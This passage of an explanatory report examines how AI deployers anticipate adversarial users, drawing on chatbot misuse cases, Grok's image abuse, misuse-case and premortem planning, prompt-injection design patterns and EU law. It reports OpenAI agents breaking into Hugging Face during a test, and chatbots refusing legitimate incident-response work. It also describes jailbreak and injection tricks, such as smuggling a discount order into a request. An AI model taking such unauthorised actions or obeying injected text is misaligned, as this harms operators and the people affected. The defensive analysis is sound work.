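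Former safety staff at AI companies told CNN that the companies knew of these risks and had the technology to prevent such planning, but chose speed over slow, expensive safety tests. One of them, former OpenAI safety lead Steven Adler, first considered in 2022 that OpenAI might indirectly contribute to a school shooting, according to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, a Romanian account of the investigation. His account is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI foresaw the danger, but he could not know what the company spent on addressing it after he left in 2024.

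The differences between the chatbots also partly support CCDH. Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, yet My AI mostly refused and ChatGPT mostly helped. If that description is right, Snapchat made similar technology refuse more often, and OpenAI could probably have done the same. But a chatbot could get a perfect score in this test by refusing everything, including harmless requests such as a new pupil asking for a map of the school. A company that chooses to answer more questions may be thinking of such users as well as its profits.

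OpenAI objected to the study's methodology and said it had introduced a new model since the tests. Perplexity also disputed the method, without explaining why. Gizmodo took the findings seriously but thought the study was limited in scope and statistical rigour. One of the study's counting rules probably raised the totals. Some chatbots began an answer, then deleted it and refused to continue, and CCDH counted this as help if the testers had recorded something usable. The rule is defensible because a real attacker could also take a screenshot, but it doesn't distinguish between guardrails that acted late and those that never acted.

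The new models did not settle the matter. The journalist Mark Follman tested ChatGPT for Mother Jones (extract in Longreads, 2026). He mentioned earlier school massacres and asked about a rifle that other attackers had used, and ChatGPT praised the weapon.

### Learning by release

OpenAI has defended release as a way to discover misuse. It initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried about malicious uses. It later expected AI to progress gradually through a series of systems, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, an approach the company calls iterative deployment.

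The best evidence for this view is a 2022 post in which OpenAI compares the misuse it had feared with the misuse it saw. The company first opened its models to a small group of outside programmers in June 2020, and it prepared mainly for misleading political content and malware. It then detected and stopped hundreds of people and groups who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role play of racist fantasies.

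OpenAI's expectations had also shaped its defences. In earlier influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), people had written long misleading articles, so the company limited the length of text its models could produce. A pilot study then showed that such limits had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk, since they can draw attention to misleading material. Another year of planning against long articles would not have helped with short posts or the medical spam.

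The post is OpenAI's own account, though, and the company had a commercial interest in concluding that it needed to release its models. OpenAI wrote that it had not anticipated some kinds of misuse, and that there were others it had anticipated but "didn't expect to be so prevalent". Releasing a model is a good way to find out how common a kind of misuse is, but a company that foresaw the misuse and expected it to be rare had already accepted some of it.

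OpenAI has also advised other companies to document known weaknesses, because in some cases prevention can't rule out unintended harm. Critics reply that this doesn't entitle a company to discover harms by testing its product on the public. Josh Golin, who campaigns for children's online safety, told Fortune (2025) that companies should not aim ChatGPT at minors until they can prove it safe for them, and objected to "uncontrolled experiments on kids". OpenAI's early release partly answers this objection, because the company kept a waiting list until it was more confident that it could detect misuse, a protection that is missing when a chatbot opens to everyone on its first day.

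A company that means to learn from release also has to pay attention to what users report. CCDH sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT output and got one response, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have read the other 19 without replying. CCDH also tested whether a newer model had improved, using requests about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Its slides, on the EU website Better Internet for Kids (2026), show harmful content in 53 per cent of GPT-5's responses and 43 per cent of GPT-4's. This is one campaign group's test of a few subjects, and OpenAI reports progress elsewhere, as with the GAO's requests. Still, public failures in earlier versions do not automatically make later ones safer.

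The case for learning by release also weakens as the lessons become public. OpenAI had few examples to study in 2020. A shop that launches an assistant in 2026 can read about the one-dollar car and know before release that customers will try to trick the assistant.

### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), is the hardest case to explain charitably. Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, and could edit pictures that people posted there. In late December 2025, many users asked it to undress people in photographs, mostly women, or to put them in revealing clothes. Grok posted the results as public replies.

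The research group AI Forensics studied images connected with 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53 per cent of the images contained people in "minimal attire", most of them women. Google's Gemini model estimated that about 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

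Much of this needed no trick. Users gave Grok a photograph and a short request in ordinary words, and it complied. Musk nevertheless suggested, in a statement quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes be the cause, and said the company would fix any such bug immediately. Some users may well have used jailbreaks to get more extreme pictures, but jailbreaks can't explain the images Grok made in response to plain requests.

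Similar abuse had happened before. In January 2024 sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X itself, where one post reportedly received more than 47 million views before it was removed. Microsoft changed its own image generator in response. In 2025 the UK Parliament passed an act that made it a crime to create or request such images of people without their consent. Both companies therefore had ample reason to expect the misuse before December 2025.

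Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, X first responded by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk's climbdown* reports that xAI restricted image editing for all users late on 14 January. Taylor Wessing notes that the changes reportedly covered Grok's public replies on X but not the separate Grok Assistant. On the morning of 15 January, people could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear in the UK, France and Belgium.

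By then governments had begun to act. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the day after. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general began investigating both companies. The Media Leader, a trade publication, reports that Ofcom could fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, seek a court order to cut off its advertising and payment services. In February Ofcom (2026) set out the next steps in its investigation and explained that the law it was using has limits in how it applies to AI chatbots.

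### Signs that tell the explanations apart

Outsiders rarely see how a company decides to launch an AI system, but they can compare what it did with what they would expect if it had failed to foresee misuse or had foreseen and accepted it.

| Sign | Oversight | Acceptance | Learning by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior warnings | None that reached the people in charge | Clear warnings, and a launch anyway | General warnings without detail |
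| Money spent on testing | Little, mostly on ordinary use | Enough to protect the company | A lot, including monitoring after launch |
| Speed of repair | Fast once someone reports the problem | Slow while the problem is cheap | Fast, with staff ready for it |
| Behaviour once costs rise | Little change, as the repair is already done | Sudden improvement | Broader checks before the next release |

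Each sign can mislead. A deployer may be slow to fix a problem because it is difficult, or quick to fix it only because of press attention.

The warnings about Grok were public and specific, so it is hard to believe that the misuse was simply overlooked. The need to release a tool to learn how people will use it is also a poor explanation, because it was already known what people do with such tools. Evidence about testing is missing, but Ofcom's investigation may supply some. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes.

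The order of the fixes suggests that X and xAI foresaw the misuse and accepted it. The warning put the responsibility on users. Limiting the feature to subscribers kept it available to paying users, although payment details may make offenders easier to trace. X and xAI restricted it for everyone only after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. The timing is not proof, because they may have needed those days to build the restriction. But they could have switched image editing off while they worked, as DPD did with its chatbot.

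The case of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus is less clear. Amazon had found the jailbreak itself by August 2024, so a failure to notice it can't explain why it still worked when Tenable published its research. Finding it also suggests that Amazon was spending something on tests. Amazon's slow repair counts against it less than X's does, because nobody knows how to make a language model immune to jailbreaks, whereas any company can withdraw an image editor. The reports about Rufus seem to have done Amazon little harm, so we can't tell how it would have behaved under pressure. Amazon probably accepted a weakness that it could reduce but not remove because it judged that a working shopping assistant was worth the risk.

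## What gets deployers to plan for adversarial users?

The most dependable way to plan for adversarial users is to assume that one will trick the model, and to design the chatbot so that little harm can result. Someone has to think of such a user first, and two planning exercises, the misuse case and the premortem, can help. Both take little effort, though the evidence for them is modest and comes from other kinds of project. EU law also includes a duty to anticipate misuse, but it won't cover most customer-service chatbots.

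### Misuse cases

Software designers often start from use cases, which describe what a system should let people do, such as order goods or change a password. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* (2001), Sindre and Opdahl proposed describing in the same way what the system should not let people do. A misuse case is a completed sequence of actions that causes a loss to the organisation or another stakeholder. The person who carries it out is called a mis-actor.

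In Sindre and Opdahl's main example, an online shop, a "crook" appears in the diagram near the customer and floods the system through the same registration function that customers use. They point out that many threats rely on a system's normal functions. Their method therefore suits chatbots, where an adversarial user needs only the chat window.

They advise teams to list the ordinary uses first, then the likely mis-actors and what each might do, and then the ordinary functions that each misuse depends on. The team chooses its defences later, so that it doesn't commit to one before it understands the problem. For the refund feature that Larkfield bought from a vendor, which pays up to £40 for damaged goods, a shortened misuse case might look like this:

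| Field | Entry for Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Ordinary function | A customer reports damaged plants and gets a refund |
| Misuser | Any customer; no technical skill; wants money, or is angry about a late parcel |
| Path | He says healthy plants arrived dead, adds a sad story and keeps going until the assistant pays |
| Worst outcome | He posts his method and other customers copy it for weeks |
| Who loses | The shop, and honest customers if refunds become slower |
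| Business rule broken | Staff always ask for a photograph |

The misuser entry matters because Sindre and Opdahl list revenge and fun as possible motives. A form with a space for annoyed customers might bring someone like Ashley Beauchamp to mind. The last row prompts the manager to write down the rule about photographs, which she had thought too obvious to mention to the vendor.

A team can also fill in such a table without learning anything. *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases* (Dashti and Radomirović, 2018) collects published examples that ignored the system they were meant to analyse. One paired the threat "launder money" with the remedy "check money laundering". A chatbot's deployer could just as easily write "prompt injection" in one column and "prevent prompt injection" in the next. An auditor might accept that, but the vendor's programmers couldn't build anything from it.

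Dashti and Radomirović recommend following the logic of each function and asking how someone could abuse it as it stands. Their example is a political party's website that won't register the same email address twice. Anyone can enter a public figure's address and learn from the error message that this person has an account. The site could email its answer to that address instead, but a prankster could then use the form to send strangers unwanted mail, so the site would also have to limit the number of messages. Larkfield's photograph rule has a similar weakness, because a customer can send a picture of somebody else's dead plant. The shop then has to decide how much more checking to do for a £40 refund.

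The evidence that misuse cases work is limited. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a thesis about one software team, found the method easy to learn and use. Attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it, may work better. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites two studies in which attack trees allowed better analysis than misuse cases. Opdahl and Sindre ran one of these studies and had little reason to favour attack trees. But the comparisons don't show how much either method would help a team that otherwise wouldn't think about attackers.

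### The premortem

A misuse case depends on someone in the room knowing how customers cheat and being willing to say so. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to get people to speak up. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein describes how the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes independently writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

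Klein argues that this makes it safe to voice doubts that would otherwise sound disloyal. In one session, a man who had said nothing during a long kick-off meeting pointed out that the software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it.

Larkfield's manager could gather five people for an hour before the launch and ask them to imagine that it is now June, the assistant has cost the shop £3,000 in false refunds, and a newspaper has printed one of its replies. Someone who handles returns might write, "It never asked for a photo." Someone else might recall getting a different company's chatbot to swear. The manager should probably add that a customer caused the failure on purpose, because people told only that the launch had failed might think mainly of outages and late deliveries.

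Klein claims that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, checked the 1989 study that Klein cites and found that Klein had misreported it. People in the study came up with about 30 per cent more reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

Collins calls the literature thin, but he describes two later experiments that support the method. Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. Losing confidence might help a manager who has just watched a flawless demonstration, but it doesn't by itself produce a better plan.

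Gallop and Bischoff compared the quality of the ideas produced by ordinary brainstorming and by premortems. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into small teams, and each team used one of the methods for 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. Those teams were also better at finding risks that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. This is the best evidence for the premortem, but the torpedo's designers did not face an opponent who would study their precautions and change tactics.

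A premortem also can't make a manager act on the list it produces. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, the leaders who ordered testers to stop their attacks already knew about a serious flaw.

### Designing for a model that gives way

A deployer that expects someone to trick its model can decide what the model is allowed to do instead of looking for the perfect system prompt. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the general principle that once an AI agent has taken in text from an untrusted source, that text should not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They doubted that anyone could reliably secure a general-purpose agent built on current language models, but thought that an agent built for one job could be made much safer by restricting what it can do.

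One of their examples is a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions and can file returns or cancel orders. They assume that each customer proves who he is, or that the software keeps the chatbot away from other people's orders. The biggest remaining problem is then what they call a "screenshot attack", in which a user gets the chatbot to write something off-topic or rude and posts it. They compare three defences:

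- A separate program decides whether each message is about furniture. This blocks few honest customers, but an attacker can put a furniture question and another question in the same message. Amazon's Rufus had similar trouble when researchers added an item of clothing to a request for acid.
- The chatbot accepts only requests that resemble an approved list, and runs the matching action. This is much harder to abuse, but it turns away any honest customer whose request the designers didn't think of.
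- The chatbot turns the message into a database query, and the software then deletes the message before the model writes its reply. A customer who asks for a quote on a car and adds an order to give him a huge discount gets the normal price, because the model no longer has his order in front of it. The reply also can't take account of anything else he wrote.

Each of these gives up some of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive. In the strictest version, the model only chooses from a menu, and the shop might do just as well by putting that menu on its website.

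Larkfield's refund feature is harder, because its purpose is to act on what an untrusted customer writes. Refunds have to depend on the customer's message, but the shop can take the decision away from the model. In a safer design, the model can only fill in a claim with an order number, an item and a reason from a fixed list. An ordinary program then checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that it hasn't already been refunded and that the customer has supplied a photograph. The program takes the price from the shop's records, pays claims of up to £15 and passes larger ones to an employee. Once the day's refunds reach £100, it stops automatic payments and alerts the manager.

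Suppose the customer with the sad story convinces the model completely that he deserves £40. The model files the claim, the program finds no photograph, and he gets nothing. If he sends a photograph of a dead plant, the claim goes to an employee, who can compare the picture with the order. He may still fool her, but he could have done that before the shop had an assistant, so the shop faces ordinary dishonesty it already knows how to handle rather than a new kind of risk.

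Human approval works only if people have time to do it properly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions. If Larkfield got 200 claims a month, a quarter of them above £15, and each took three minutes to check, checking only those above £15 would take two and a half hours a month. Checking every claim would take ten hours, and the employee might start approving them without looking. She should also see the photograph and the order record rather than the assistant's summary, which the customer may have influenced.

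Monitoring matters for the small refunds. Without the daily limit, if someone posted the trick on a gardening forum, readers could empty the shop's account £15 at a time. With the limit but no alert, the shop could still lose about £3,000 in a month.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their designs with reasoning and ten worked examples rather than measurements of deployed products. Their reasoning is strong for actions such as refunds, because users can't manipulate a program that ignores the conversation unless its programmer made a mistake. Roy and colleagues' tests of hiring systems support the same conclusion, since outside checks on who may authorise what greatly reduced successful attacks. These measures don't stop the model from writing a rude poem. Larkfield can prevent that with fixed replies, or keep the livelier assistant and accept an occasional embarrassment.

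### Staged access

Another way to limit the damage is to control who gets a powerful feature first. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models it judged able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release began, named malicious users as one of two routes to severe harm. The other was the model taking unauthorised actions by itself, a risk that had become urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

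OpenAI gave only a small group of testers full access to Astra's cyber features. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI did not name the companies. OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident that the features helped defenders without helping attackers too much. It also released the model itself in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and businesses that build on OpenAI's models were to follow within days.

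OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse more. In the company's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still didn't refuse every request, OpenAI added separate classifiers and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky.

These precautions can hinder honest users. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, had already met this problem while responding to it. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused to help, and Hugging Face said it was forced to turn to an open-source Chinese model.

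A small shop can't investigate its customers like this, but it can introduce an assistant gradually. Larkfield could let staff use it first, then customers with an account, and then everyone. This would limit the damage from early mistakes but teach the shop little about adversarial users, because the first people to get access are the ones it has most reason to trust. A short trial may also include no adversarial conversations.

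The shop would gain more by introducing the assistant's powers gradually. In the first month it could look up orders, in the second it could prepare refund claims for staff to approve, and only after that could it start paying small ones. By then the staff would have read several hundred claims and know what false ones look like. A shop that skips this because the spring rush is coming can still keep refunds switched off until the summer.

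### Legal duties

Legal duties could influence deployers that would never hold a premortem. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, which divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. In a chain like Larkfield's, the provider would usually be the vendor.

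Article 3 of the Act, quoted in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Deployers can no longer easily argue that nobody could foresee jailbreaks, now that so many ordinary users say they have tried to get past a refusal. AAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, interprets the duty as covering use by a malicious actor.

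Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use, and keep doing so while the system is in service. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, also requires the provider to test the system before release against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. Any risk that remains must be one that the provider judges acceptable, so a company that has foreseen some misuse and decided to tolerate it may still comply.

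Article 15 adds that high-risk systems must be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It mentions inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. This wording fits older attacks on spam filters and image classifiers better than it fits jailbreaks, which get a model to do something it is already able to do. Lawyers may also disagree about whether a customer counts as an unauthorised third party when the shop invited him to use its chatbot.

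Deployers have lighter duties. Under Article 26 they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that providers should describe foreseeable misuse in those instructions. The Act therefore gives providers most of the responsibility for anticipating attackers. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it.

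These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery. The hiring systems that Roy and colleagues tested would be covered from December 2027, but an assistant that discusses parcels or sells cars would not normally count as high-risk.

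Here too, there is a danger that providers will comply only on paper. A provider could write "users may attempt prompt injection" in its risk file and "users must not attempt prompt injection" in its instructions, and change nothing in the product. One engineer told Ren and colleagues that her company aimed to be the second least compliant, so this approach would probably be familiar to her. Regulators would have to ask what a provider changed as a result of its analysis, which takes more skill than checking whether a document exists.

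The UK government chose voluntary guidance, and published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025 for organisations that run AI systems as well as those that develop them. Under the code, they should assess threats, test their systems and monitor how those systems behave, among other things. In April 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, issued a technical specification based on the code. That specification has since become a European standard, EN 304 223. Larkfield doesn't have to follow the code or the standard, but the shop could ask its vendor whether the product meets the standard.

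For an ordinary shop, existing law on what businesses tell their customers may matter more. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It said Moffatt could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date. Another page on the website said the opposite, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt, the customer, had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest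 and fees.

Nobody had tricked Air Canada's chatbot in the Moffatt case, and it may not have been an AI model. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the decision doesn't make clear what technology the chatbot used, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The case still shows that a company can't expect to escape responsibility by treating its chatbot as a separate entity. But Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to believe the chatbot. Chris Bakke, who told a car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said, could hardly claim that he had relied on its offer of a car for a dollar. The decision therefore gives companies a stronger reason to check their chatbots' facts than to prepare for users who trick them.

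### What a small firm can afford

A shop with twelve employees can't spend weeks on safeguards the way a large developer can. If the law required every small deployer to hire professional attackers, many would give up on chatbots or, more likely, buy the cheapest certificate available.

The planning exercises cost far less. An hour-long premortem with five people takes five hours of working time, and the misuse case above would take an afternoon at most. The refund program is more expensive because someone has to write and maintain it. If Larkfield paid £4,000 for its own version, it would have to prevent 100 false refunds of £40 to recover the money. A vendor with 200 shops could build the same checks for perhaps £20,000, or £100 a shop. That is a good reason to put most of the duty on vendors, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, although vendors would still need shops to tell them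 how customers cheat.

A shop that can't afford any of this can still choose which features to switch on. Sindre and Opdahl suggested that a team should count the security cost of a function when it decides what to build first. An automatic refund, for example, may look cheap only because nobody has counted the cost of false claims. Larkfield could let the assistant look up parcels and give customers a link to the old refund form, which has a box for the photograph.
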